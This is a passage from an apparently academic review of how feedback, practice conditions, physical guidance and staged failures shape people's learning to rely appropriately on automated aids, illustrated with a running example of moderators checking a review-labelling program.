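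In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that these results are so discouraging because the participants had little chance to learn. They recorded how each of the 74 studies was set up. The median number of trials was 30, and most of the effect sizes came from single sessions without practice trials. Only 10 studies told participants the right answers during the main task, and these supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes.

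Berger and colleagues then compared studies with and without feedback, again measuring the combination against the better partner. The estimate was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. They estimate the difference at 0.34, with a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69, and call the evidence tentative. The difference was larger, at 0.60 (0 to 0.94), in studies where the AI explained its recommendations. In those studies, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner when there was no feedback (−0.31). With feedback, the estimate was 0.30, but the interval included zero. Without explanations, there was no sign that feedback mattered.

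Berger and colleagues interpret this as a matter of verification. An explanation points to features of the case, but people must learn the outcome to find out whether those features go with right answers. For example, a moderator who sees the program highlight the word "amazing" in twenty reviews can judge whether the highlighting looks sensible, but needs the outcomes to notice that the program is usually wrong when it relies on that word alone.

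The idea is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. None of the 74 studies varied feedback while holding the rest constant, so the studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the others in tasks, participants or payment. The direction of the result held when Berger and colleagues accounted for each study characteristic that Vaccaro and colleagues had considered, but other differences could still explain it. The result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes from five publications, so one unusual study could strongly influence it.

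The estimates may also be too low, because most studies averaged performance over all trials, including the early ones, before people had learned anything. In the three studies where Berger and colleagues could examine individual trials, people moved towards a better-performing AI over time if they had informative signals to learn from.

### Experiments that varied the feedback

A more direct test is to give feedback to only some people, chosen at random. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, did this with 80 students, who judged from the length of some bars which simulated products were faulty. An alarm system recommended "Sort out" or "Pass". For half of the students the system was more accurate than they were, and for the other half it was less accurate than they were. In each half, some students were told after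 every decision whether they had been right.

Wiczorek and Meyer measured performance as sensitivity (d′), which is zero for guessing and rises as people get better at telling faulty products from good ones. The table gives d′ and the accuracy it implies for someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

| Aid | Student alone | Aid alone | Together, no feedback | Together, with feedback |
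|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate aid | 1.79 (81%) | 2.60 (90%) | 2.00 (84%) | 2.48 (89%) |
| Less accurate aid | 1.79 (81%) | 1.05 (70%) | 1.60 (79%) | 1.61 (79%) |

Feedback closed most of the gap between the students and the better aid. It made no difference with the poorer aid, and students using that aid did worse than they had alone. Feedback made students more likely to follow the aid's recommendations, and this increase did not differ significantly between the two aids. Students may therefore have improved with the better aid because they followed it more in general, not because they could better tell when it was wrong. Feedback did not change their trust ratings.

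Students with the poorer aid may have had a better option than ignoring it, which is what Wiczorek and Meyer say they should have done. If the aid's errors were unrelated to the length of the bars, a student who followed it only in borderline cases could have reached about 84%, better than working alone. Few people seem to have found this strategy, with or without feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they feel they should give some weight to even a poor aid's advice and contribute something themselves even when the aid is very good.

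All 80 students had received feedback on 80 training trials with the aid before the main block of 200, so the experiment compared continuing the feedback with stopping it. Wiczorek and Meyer did not then retest the group that continued to receive feedback without it, although researchers in motor learning regard such a test as essential.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger study, run first with 800 people and then with 711. Participants predicted whether couples who met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They first gave a probability for each of 12 couples on their own, with the first two couples as practice. They then went through the same couples again, saw the prediction of a model that was about 79% accurate, and could revise their answer. Some learned after each couple what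 had happened. Some also saw a chart of the factors behind the model's predictions.

Ahn and colleagues measured reliance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) ÷ (first prediction − AI prediction)

If someone's first answer is 40%, the AI's answer is 70% and the person's final answer is 55%, the weight is 0.5. A final answer of 70% gives a weight of 1. Weights can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A final answer of 85% gives 1.5, which Ahn and colleagues call overshooting, and a final answer of 25% gives −0.5, which they call contradicting.

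Feedback increased the weight of advice in both experiments, by a little under a third of a standard deviation. It reduced participants' errors significantly only in the first experiment, and by less than it increased their reliance. It also made their behaviour more extreme, with overshooting rising from 8.5% to 21.3% of cases and contradicting from 3.2% to 6.6%. This was partly because of how people reacted to single outcomes. When someone had moved towards the AI's prediction and it turned out to be worse than their own, they gave its advice less weight on the next couple and tended to make a larger error.

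That reaction matches the worked step in Li and Steyvers' model, where a single wrong answer lowered the expected accuracy by eight points. An aid that is right four times out of five will make errors, and one error is weak evidence about the next case. Someone who responds strongly to each outcome will keep alternating between trusting the aid too much and trusting it too little.

Overshooting is harder to judge. Ahn and colleagues treat it as a form of overtrust, but in their own regression the benefit of advice was greatest at a weight of about 2, well into the range of overshooting. This is probably due in part to their measure of error, which was the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. If a couple really has a 70% chance of a second date, a prediction of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a prediction of 100% has one of 0.30. Because the measure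 favours bold predictions, some of the improvement in the first experiment may come from boldness rather than better use of the advice.

Berger and colleagues found a larger effect where people had both explanations and feedback. Ahn and colleagues assigned both at random among 1,511 people and found no sign that the two worked better together, either for reliance or for accuracy. Ten couples may be too few for people to learn how useful the explanations are, but a randomised test of this size is stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated studies. Testing the claim that explanations become useful once people have feedback would require a longer experiment of the same kind.

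### Knowing that an adviser is good and still not using it well

People might use an adviser poorly because they haven't worked out how good it is, or because they don't apply what they have worked out. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations. Across two experiments, 89 people estimated which direction a cloud of dots was moving, saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, and gave a final answer. They learned the right answer after every trial. Each person worked with seven advisers in turn, with 54 trials per adviser in the first experiment.

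Zonca and colleagues based the advisers on each participant's results. One adviser was 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant and another was 20 points less accurate. One had higher average confidence and another had lower. One had confidence scores that closely tracked its accuracy, and another had scores that did not track it at all. The last matched the participant. The design is unusual because it shows how the same person responds to advisers whose quality relative to their own is known.

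People gave more weight to some advisers than to others, and this generally improved their accuracy. But they fell well short of what a statistically ideal decision-maker could have achieved with the same information, especially when the adviser was good. They gave too much weight to their own judgement and confidence, and they didn't consistently apply what they knew about an adviser to the current trial. The same errors persisted in the second experiment, even though Zonca and colleagues told each participant the adviser's characteristics and the participant's own.

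This result is awkward for a trainer, because feedback can show moderator B that the program is better on short reviews, and B may remember this and still prefer their own opinion when a particular review seems genuine. *They don’t Know Better than I do* reports something similar for advice from a human crowd. In one experiment, 100 people judged the direction of moving dots, and practice trials with feedback showed them that the majority was always right. For the final decision, 68 still chose to look at the dots themselves instead of seeing the group's answer. The proportion was about the same in an earlier experiment without feedback.

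### Late and noisy outcomes

In all these experiments, people received correct answers within seconds. At work, people may learn an outcome only after many other decisions have affected it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval game. Once a minute for up to seven minutes, a player divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI adviser recommended how many to send to attack and another how many to keep for defence. Players could see a running score, but it combined the effects of several earlier decisions, and they saw the final result only after the game.

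The 26 players changed their strategy more after bad games than after good ones, but the changes had little to do with what had gone wrong. They often failed to identify the decisions that had caused a bad result, and tended to blame one of the two advisers without good reason. The study was small, and the advisers were poorly trained in two of the six games, so a lesson from one game did not always apply to the next. But the difficulty Parakh and Feigh describe is general. In Li and Steyvers's model, each outcome changes the person's beliefs about the one answer it belongs to. If people can't tell which answer that is, they may change a belief that was right.

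Noise in the outcomes is a separate problem. On short reviews, moderator A is right 70% of the time and the program 60%. If their errors are independent, A is right and the program wrong on 28% of short reviews, while the program is right and A wrong on 18%. Chance can easily hide this difference of ten reviews in a hundred. A would need the outcomes of about 180 short reviews before the difference reached twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. That is six times the median number of trials in the studies that Berger and colleagues examined.

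Suppose that one in five of the "right answers" A receives is wrong, perhaps because they come from complaints or a hurried second opinion. The apparent difference shrinks from ten reviews in a hundred to six, and A needs about 500 short reviews. By then A's own accuracy may have changed. People can therefore learn large differences quickly from feedback, such as the contrast between high and low confidence in Li and Steyvers' experiment. Feedback is much less useful for comparing two nearly equal sources, though choosing the wrong one also does less harm in that case.

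### Aids that nobody consults

The last difficulty is that people choose how often they use an aid, and so how much they learn about it. Suppose that many users each try an aid that is right 80% of the time. They use it for five cases, give it up if it is right on three or fewer, and otherwise continue. About 26% of them will give it up through bad luck. On average, these people have seen it succeed 55% of the time, and since they no longer use it, nothing corrects that impression. Those who continue may overrate the aid at first, but they eventually learn that it is right 80% of the time. In the long run, users' average estimate of its accuracy is about 73%, so as a group they underrate the aid even though each of them reasoned sensibly from what they saw.

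Researchers on learning call this the hot stove effect, a name that Denrell and March used in 2001. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows that the bias appears even if people only sample an option less after a bad impression, whereas earlier theory assumed that they avoid it completely. Moderators who still check the program now and then can therefore still be biased against it. Their low opinion will last longer than a high one would, because they gather evidence against it more slowly.

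The order of successes and failures then matters too. Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) simulated this effect with a computer model of human memory in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*. The model had to find targets in aerial images with help from one of two sources. An automated pointer answered instantly and was right 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The model stored each experience and predicted the result of each choice from similar past experiences, giving more weight to recent ones.

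In one version of the task, the model chose the commander 28% of the time. This rose to 40% when Lebiere and colleagues added failures of the pointer at random, and to 49% when they concentrated about the same number of added failures in the first third of the session. Concentrating them in the middle third had much the same effect as spreading them out. They attribute the larger effect of early failures to the absence of established trust at the start. Less frequent use of the pointer probably adds to it, because once the model turns to the commander, it gains few new successes with the pointer to offset the early failures. These are simulations, and the model had previously matched behaviour in a group of only 16 people, so the percentages are predictions that still need testing.

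People can see a biased sample of a program's results even when its advice is always shown. If the program labels every review on A's screen, A can learn even from the labels A rejects, as long as A later finds out whether those reviews were fake. But if A hears only from writers who complain that their reviews were removed, A will learn about genuine reviews that the program called fake and not about the fakes it caught, because the people who wrote those have little reason to complain. The program will then look much worse than it is. When the advice is optional, as with the help button in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who dislike effort may hardly ever look at it.

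A trainer can avoid much of this by choosing the cases for the user. The program's old labels are as informative as new ones, so the trainer can collect past reviews whose status is now settled, including those where moderators ignored the program. A and B can then judge them in an afternoon, seeing the correct answer after each one. They would see the program's successes as well as its failures, and A could get through 180 short reviews without waiting months for the outcomes.

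## What motor learning shows about feedback and dependence on help

After an afternoon of judging old reviews and seeing the correct answers, moderators A and B will probably score better than they did at the start. On Monday they face a new queue without the answers, and only the program to help. Their afternoon scores may not predict how well they do then, because each answer could have guided the next judgement without teaching them much that lasts. Researchers in motor learning, who study how people learn skilled movements, have worked on this problem for decades. They have also studied people who learn while a machine moves the controls with them. But most of their experiments measured skill, and only a few measured how far people relied on the help.

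### The guidance hypothesis

Much of this research concerns knowledge of results, which is feedback about the outcome of one's own movement. For example, someone trying to complete a movement in exactly 550 milliseconds might hear after each attempt how long it took. In simple tasks, people improve faster during practice if they get this information more often or more precisely, but that doesn't necessarily mean they learn more.

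Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter challenged that conclusion in a 1984 review. *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training* (Schmidt and Shapiro, 1988) summarises their argument that a practice score reflects both a lasting change in what the person can do and the temporary effects of the practice conditions. A learner who hears that a movement was 30 milliseconds too slow can speed up on the next attempt without developing any feel for the right speed. To measure the lasting change, researchers wait a while and then test every group under the same conditions, usually without feedback. They call this a retention test, or a transfer test if the task is new.

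The 1984 review found only a few experiments with such a test. In two of them, people learned to move to a set position. Every group got feedback ten times, but some people got it on every attempt and others on one attempt in ten. Those who got it every time were more accurate during practice but less accurate on a later day without feedback. Experiments from the 1960s found the same reversal when people got all their results at the end of a set of attempts, for example 20.

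According to the guidance hypothesis, this happens because learners who get feedback after every attempt come to depend on it. The feedback helps them while they have it by guiding them to the right movement, but they neglect other things they need to learn, such as noticing their own errors. Schmidt and Shapiro, working for the US Army, were thinking of marksmanship. A soldier who learns at once where each shot landed during training may do badly on a battlefield where dust and smoke hide the target.

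Extra practice could explain the difference in the positioning experiments, however, because people who got feedback on one attempt in ten made 100 attempts to get their ten results, while those who got it every time made only ten. Schmidt and Shapiro tried to separate the effects of practice and feedback frequency with 48 students, who moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and aimed for a total time of 550 milliseconds. One group made 102 attempts with feedback on each, another made 102 with feedback on every third, and the last made 34 with feedback on each.

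With equal practice, people who received feedback on every third attempt made larger errors during training than people who received it on every attempt. When both groups were tested without feedback two days later, the group that had received less feedback was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant. Schmidt and Shapiro nevertheless conclude from their series of experiments that less feedback during practice improves retention.

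### What the pooled experiments show

Textbooks adopted the hypothesis, and many researchers tested it. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, combined 75 results from 61 papers, with 2,228 participants. They found no significant effect of giving feedback less often, whether during practice, soon afterwards or in a delayed test. The hypothesis predicts that the effect should change between the earlier measurements and the delayed test, but they found no significant change. Results varied widely between experiments, and none of the study characteristics they examined explained the variation.

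A preregistered analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, reached a similar result. It identified 74 suitable articles, but most lacked some of the necessary data, which left 37 studies with 1,145 participants. People who had received less feedback did better by 0.21 standard deviations in delayed tests and by 0.06 in immediate ones. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47).

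McKay and colleagues conclude that the experiments were severely underpowered, meaning too small to reliably detect the effects being studied. The average is about 30 participants per result. An experiment that splits 30 people into two groups of 15 has less than a 10% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.21 at the usual significance threshold. An 80% chance would require about 350 people per group.

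These results considerably weaken the case for the practical advice that many people took from the hypothesis. A trainer has no solid reason to withhold the correct answer from moderators A and B on some reviews in the hope that they will remember more, although the pooled estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

The argument for testing people without the training aid still holds whether or not feedback makes people dependent, because removing the answers is the only way to find out how well moderators perform without them. The meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues is also limited to feedback that people receive after a movement, so it provides little evidence about help that moves a learner's hand.

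Which attempts people get feedback on may matter more than how often they get it. In a putting experiment by Abbas and North, people who got feedback after good attempts were more motivated, more confident and more accurate than two other feedback groups, and the advantage lasted for at least a week. Feedback can encourage learners as well as inform them. But giving feedback only on good attempts would be risky when training reliance. If moderator A saw the answers only for reviews that A had judged correctly, A would overestimate their own accuracy and overrule the program too often.

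### Learning to steer a cursor with a forearm muscle

Few experiments on feedback in motor learning have also measured trust. O'Meara, Karasinski and colleagues (2021) did so in *Effects of Augmented Feedback and Motor Learning Adaptation on Human-Automation Interaction Factors*. In their experiment, 48 students learned to move a cursor to a target by tensing a forearm muscle. Electrodes picked up the muscle's electrical signal, and the students combined short and long contractions, rather like Morse code. Two contractions selected up, down, left or right, and a third moved the cursor. Students had 60 seconds to reach the target and hold the cursor there for one second.

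O'Meara and colleagues divided the students into four groups of 12.

| Group | Conditions during training |
|---|---|
| Control | Students saw the cursor move |
| Concurrent feedback | The cursor also changed colour whenever the muscle signal was strong enough to register |
| Terminal feedback | The edge of the display also changed colour after a command, showing how the system had interpreted it |
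| Adaptive threshold | Students saw the same display as the control group, but the signal strength they needed varied from trial to trial |

All students completed 120 training trials in blocks of ten. They then did 40 evaluation trials with the control group's display and a fixed threshold. After every block, they rated their mental workload and completed a 12-statement questionnaire about their trust in the system.

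Students who received concurrent feedback reached significantly more targets than the control group in each of the first six blocks. The terminal feedback group started at the control group's level but improved faster, and was significantly ahead in blocks 4 and 5. After block 6, no group differed significantly from the control group.

When the feedback was removed in block 13, success rates did not fall in any group, which suggests that the students had not come to depend on it. Over the whole evaluation phase, they reached about 86% of the targets. O'Meara and colleagues also tested how accurately the students could produce each command on request. Accuracy improved with training and did not differ significantly between the groups.

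The adaptive threshold group had the hardest training and did worse during it than either feedback group. Only a fifth of these students' training trials used the standard threshold, but they did not do measurably worse than the other groups in the evaluation. O'Meara and colleagues had expected the varied practice to produce the best command of the muscle signal, but it did not.

Two features of the study weaken this evidence against dependence. The groups had converged halfway through training, so the feedback no longer gave anyone a measurable advantage by the time it ended. A student who lost it in block 3 might well have done worse. Also, the guidance hypothesis makes its main prediction about performance after a delay, but O'Meara and colleagues tested students only in the same session as the training.

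Trust rose over the session, and no group's score differed significantly from the control group's in any block. The adaptive threshold group reported less trust than the concurrent feedback group in five blocks, all during training. The control group had no extra feedback to rate, so its answers must have been about the cursor system as a whole. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much students trusted the feedback itself.

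Students also didn't have to decide whether to rely on the feedback. They could not switch off the feedback or the varying threshold, and the colours showed what the system had registered, so they had no wrong advice to reject. The system was not entirely the same for every user either, because the experimenters calibrated the muscle signal for each person by hand. The experiment is good evidence that feedback speeds up early learning of an unfamiliar control, but it doesn't show whether such training helps people decide when to follow an automated system.

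People can also trust a more helpful aid less. In *Combating Spatial Disorientation in a Dynamic Self-Stabilization Task Using AI Assistants* (Mannan, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), 20 people tried to balance a simulated pendulum with poor visual information about its position. The assistants trained by reinforcement learning were more effective than the others, but people trusted and liked them less.

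### When a machine does part of the movement

An aid that guides a learner's arm, or corrects a driver's steering, does part of the task itself. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite (1994), in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning*, had people practise moving to a target with physical guidance or feedback, which they received either frequently throughout or less and less often. Frequent physical guidance led to the poorest retention. In a transfer test, the people who had received frequent help of either kind were the least accurate. This supports the guidance hypothesis and suggests that physical help may carry a greater risk of dependence than feedback. However, this is only one experiment in a field where many experiments have been too small.

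One possible reason is slacking, which means that learners put in less effort when a robot corrects their errors. Emken and colleagues offered an explanation for this kind of behaviour in 2007. They proposed that people adjust their movements to keep down a weighted sum of error and effort, and not error alone. Effort then changes from one attempt to the next according to a rule such as

next effort = f × current effort + g × current error

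The number f is slightly below 1, so effort gradually falls unless an error raises it again. The number g determines how much a given error raises it.

Suppose, using invented values, that a movement needs 10 units of force, the error is the force still missing, f is 0.9 and g is 0.3. A learner working alone settles at an effort of 7.5, which leaves an error of 2.5. At that point, the learner loses 0.75 units of effort to drift and regains 0.75 in response to the error. If a robot supplies part of the missing force, the learner settles at a lower effort.

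| Practice | Learner's effort | Error during practice | Error on first attempt without the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robot supplies half of the missing force | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Robot supplies 80% of the missing force | 3.75 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

The learner with the most help does best during practice and worst without the robot. The guidance hypothesis predicts this kind of reversal. In the model the loss is brief, because the large error makes the learner work harder. After training with the most helpful robot, the error falls from 6.25 on the first attempt without it to just under 3 on the fifth. A large error on the first attempt might not matter in a video game, but it could injure someone when the learner is a driver or a surgeon.

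A robot could avoid the sudden jump by fading its help. If its share of the missing force falls slowly from 80% to nothing, the learner's effort rises to 7.5 and the error never exceeds 2.5. In this model, the learner makes smaller errors than someone who practises alone, which makes practice safer, but reaches the same final skill level.

Help that doesn't fade can leave people worse off than no help. In a 2009 study by Li, Patoglu and O'Malley, some people trained for a month on a target-hitting task in a virtual environment, with a controller that corrected their errors at a fixed strength. When they performed the task without the controller at the end, they did worse than people who had practised unaided.

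Slacking is a form of reliance, since the learner leaves work to the robot, but it doesn't require any belief about how good the robot is. In the model, effort falls simply because errors have become smaller, so telling learners how often the robot fails might not stop the slacking. Moderators could perhaps slack similarly, by reading reviews less carefully because the program's labels keep their error rate down. The motor experiments don't test this, and reading a review may differ too much from pushing a lever for the model to apply.

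### Adapting to a controller that stays the same

Shared control systems blend a person's commands with those of an automated controller, which often has to guess the person's goal from their movements. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (2024), Aronson and Short argue that people notice how the combined system behaves and change their commands to suit it. Designers commonly assume that people will steer the same way with the controller as without it.

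Twenty-four people played a computer game in which they moved a spiked ball to pop bubbles. The ball could cross the window in less than a second, so it was hard to control unaided. Each person played once with full control, once with the ball following the average of their command and an automated controller's, and once with the controller moving the ball by itself. In the last condition, the controller used the player's key presses only to infer which bubble they wanted.

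People popped more bubbles with each increase in assistance. With full control, some said they moved along diagonals or lined up several bubbles, while with the averaged controls, many said they pointed the ball towards a cluster and left the details to the controller. They pressed the keys for the smallest share of the time when the controller moved the ball by itself. Nobody had trained them to do this, and each game lasted only a minute.

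Aronson and Short's second study is more relevant to over-reliance. People in a public space steered a robot to pick up a cup while the "assistance" pushed it towards the wrong goals. Aronson and Short report that participants could overcome this and reach the cup. People can therefore correct for wrong help, at least when they know what they want and can see the robot moving away from it.

A moderator can rarely see an error as it develops, because a wrong label on a review looks much like a right one and nothing on the screen shows the mistake. The robot study is encouraging for physical assistance, where people can see errors developing. It is less informative about diagnostic software and other aids whose errors come to light later.

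### Measuring how far people follow a guiding force

Gibo, Plaisier and colleagues in Delft measured reliance on physical help directly in *Reliance on haptic assistance reflected in haptic cue weighting* (2018). They had 16 people reach for a hidden target along a curved wall. A red dash on the screen suggested where the target was. A robotic handle gave a second suggestion by guiding the hand towards a point on the wall, with a force weak enough to resist. The two suggestions usually differed, and people saw the true target after each reach.

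The dash had a typical error (standard deviation) of 1.6 cm throughout, while the force's was 3.2 cm in some blocks and 0.8 cm in others. Gibo and colleagues told one group whether the force was currently dependable, while the other group had to work it out from experience.

They measured how far each person's hand ended up from the place suggested by the force, relative to the distance between the two suggestions:

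weight on the dash = (final position − force's suggestion) ÷ (dash's position − force's suggestion)

If the dash is 4 cm to the right of the place suggested by the force and the hand ends up 1 cm to the right of that place, the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the person followed only the force, and a weight of 1 means they followed only the dash. Gibo and colleagues estimated each person's weight from many reaches because a single reach contains some random error.

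If we ignore the person's own unsteadiness, the best weight depends only on the two typical errors:

best weight on the dash = (force's error)² ÷ [(force's error)² + (dash's error)²]

This gives 0.80 when the force is unreliable and 0.20 when it is reliable. Gibo and colleagues show one example participant whose weights were close to these, at 0.70 and 0.17. Both groups shifted towards the dash when the force became less reliable, but the group that knew how reliable the force was shifted sooner.

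The speed of the change matters. Someone who used the best weight with an unreliable force would have a typical error of about 1.4 cm. If they kept using the weight of 0.20 that had suited the reliable force, their typical error would be about 2.6 cm, which is worse than if they ignored the force altogether. Telling people that a system's reliability has changed can prevent the errors they would make while finding out for themselves.

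This experiment bears directly on appropriate reliance because everyone worked with the same kind of guiding force, people could resist it, and Gibo and colleagues recorded how much they followed it. Participants seem to have weighed their sources better than those in Zonca and colleagues' study, who gave too much weight to their own judgement. One reason may be that neither suggestion was their own, so they had no opinion to defend. The large change in reliability may also have helped, since the force's typical error was four times as great in the unreliable blocks as in the reliable ones.

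People in this task could also compromise between two sources. When both have random errors, a correctly weighted position between them is more accurate on average than either one. A moderator can't choose a point halfway between "genuine" and "fake", so learning to rely a little less on a steering aid doesn't necessarily teach someone when to overrule a label.

### Assistance that leaves room for learning

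A designer who worries about dependence can change the aid itself. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, start from a common form of shared control:

applied control = a × expert controller's command + (1 − a) × person's command

The number a sets the level of assistance. Suppose a is 0.8, a driver turns the wheel 10 degrees, and the expert controller would turn it 20. The car responds as if the wheel had turned 18 degrees. It takes the corner well, so the driver may conclude that 10 degrees was about right.

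Proximal State Nudging steers people towards situations in which they are likely to learn. It estimates how learnable a situation is by comparing how well people do from there with and without help. If help makes little difference, the situation is either too easy or too hard to teach much. The method then chooses among possible courses by a weighted sum of learnability and task performance. It can also reduce the level of assistance, a, in learnable situations by multiplying it by (1 − learnability). With a learnability of 0.5, the level in the example would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, and the car would respond as if the wheel had turned by 14 degrees, so the driver would feel more of the effect of turning too little.

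Srivastava and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with 60 people, mostly students. Half drove laps of a race track and half practised parallel parking. In each task, one group practised with the new method, one with fixed blending at a level of 0.8, and one without help. Everyone drove unaided before and after practice.

On the race track, people who had practised with the new method improved their unaided lap times about five times as much as those who had practised with fixed blending. People who had practised alone improved their lap times even more, but their steering became less smooth and less like an expert's than the new-method group's. They also had more than twice as many collisions during practice as either group with help.

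In the parking task, the new method's advantage was clearest when people had to park from an angle they had not practised. People trained with the new method improved more than seven times as much on this test as those who had practised with fixed blending. They also had fewer collisions during practice than people who practised alone, although fixed blending was safer still. When asked what they had learned, they tended to describe parking strategies, such as where to turn the wheel, while people who had practised alone mostly mentioned how sensitive the steering was.

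The ratios of five and seven may be less impressive than they sound, because a ratio of two improvements becomes very large when the smaller one is close to zero. Each group had only ten people, and they practised for just two laps or four parking attempts. The tests took place in the same hour-or-so session as the practice, so they don't show whether the skill lasts, and Srivastava and colleagues call for longer studies.

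In simulations with artificial learners, the method updated its estimates as the learners improved. With the human drivers, however, Srivastava and colleagues used fixed estimates from other novices, which for parking came from 272 attempts by 17 people. The aid responded to the car's position and speed but did not use a record of who was driving. The results therefore suggest that even a generic aid can preserve skill better if its designers consider what novices need to practise.

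### Why unaided skill matters for reliance

Srivastava and colleagues measured how well people drove without help, but not whether they knew when to accept it. Most research on feedback and physical guidance has the same gap. A retention test in motor learning normally removes the help because the learner is supposed to manage without it. Moderators A and B will keep their program after training but lose the trainer's correct answers. An equivalent test would leave the program on, withhold the answers, and record which labels the moderators follow.

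Unaided skill still matters for reliance because it affects when a person should follow an aid. Suppose moderator A leaves most of the work to the program for a year, and A's accuracy on short reviews falls from 70% to 55%, below the program's 60%. A should now follow the program on those reviews too, but may keep overruling it out of confidence in their earlier skill.

A's everyday results would not reveal the change, since they come from A and the program together. The problem is worse for a driver with blended steering, who may be unable to feel which part of a good turn was their own. Occasionally practising without the aid, and finding out the results, would help both of them keep up their skill. It would also give them a current estimate of their own accuracy.

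## Warning trainees of failures and letting them experience failures

Practising without an aid keeps up a person's own skill, but it doesn't show them what the aid's failures look like. Trainers can prepare trainees for these failures by warning them that the aid sometimes fails, or by making it fail while they practise. A warning takes a minute, while staged failures take much longer and might teach people to distrust a good aid, so it matters how much they improve on a warning. Much of the evidence comes from the psychologist Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin, who ran several experiments on one simulated task.

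### A life-support system with an imperfect aid

Their participants, mostly engineering students, looked after the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft. The system normally kept oxygen, pressure and other quantities within limits by itself, but occasionally a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm and displayed a diagnosis. Participants could check the aid against raw data such as tank levels and flow rates. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it, and only for ten seconds, so the clicks recorded which readings each person had looked up.

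In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 students and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they practised on ten faults with a diagnostic aid. Bahner and colleagues told all of them that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. The aid then handled all ten faults correctly for half of the students. For the other half, it raised no alarm for two of the ten, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they noticed.

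The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine, the 11th and the 12th correctly. It missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and experience of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings looked up per minute before a fault, with no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |

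The groups were small. The 18% is 2 people out of 11, and the 80% seems to be 8 out of 10. Still, the difference at the first missed fault is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

By the second missed fault, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others, apparently because experiencing one real failure had taught them what the warning had not. Staging failures in training may therefore teach people little that they wouldn't learn anyway, but it lets them learn it in a setting where an unnoticed fault does no damage.

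### Lessons that stay with one function

The misses in training had no visible effect on how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups.

This makes sense if the two kinds of checking are separate habits. To catch a missed fault, people have to look at the readings while nothing seems wrong, whereas to catch a wrong diagnosis they have to look after the alarm and before ordering the repair. A missed fault in training shows them what can happen if they neglect the first habit, but nothing about the second. The second habit clearly mattered, since students who caught the wrong diagnosis had looked up 89% of the relevant readings over the first nine faults, compared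 with 49% for those who followed it.

Bahner and colleagues also describe the reverse of this result, from a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which the aid gave some participants false diagnoses during training. These participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been warned, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the alarm was silent. Even with such training in the programme, some people followed a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% did so in a 24-participant experiment published by Bahner, Hueper and Manzey in 2008.

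The comparison of how many students followed the wrong diagnosis has two weaknesses. With 11 or 12 people in each group, only a very large difference would have been detectable. Students in both groups had also already worked through two missed faults in the test, because the wrong diagnosis came last. The comparison of checking over the first nine faults doesn't have this second weakness, since the aid had not yet failed in the test. The order of the faults also makes the 74% more striking, because these students accepted the wrong diagnosis even though they had just had two chances to see the alarm fail.

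A later experiment tested 45 people on a simulated process control task a week after training. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when its diagnoses failed.

Distrust that stays with one function is an example of Lee and See's functional specificity. Bahner and colleagues regard it as desirable, and it would be if the diagnoses had been more dependable than the alarm. But the students in the misses group had no good evidence of that. They had seen the aid give at most ten correct diagnoses, and a diagnostic function that fails once in 20 times would get ten in a row right 60% of the time. Trainers also cannot count on distrust staying with one function, because Muir and Moray found in 1996 that it spread between the functions of a system.

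Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function of the aid. For the review program in the earlier example, this could mean showing moderators both genuine reviews that it labels as fake and fake reviews that it labels as genuine. A moderator who has seen only the first kind of error may learn to check every "fake" label carefully but keep accepting "genuine" labels without checking them.

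### Why one failure outweighs many successes

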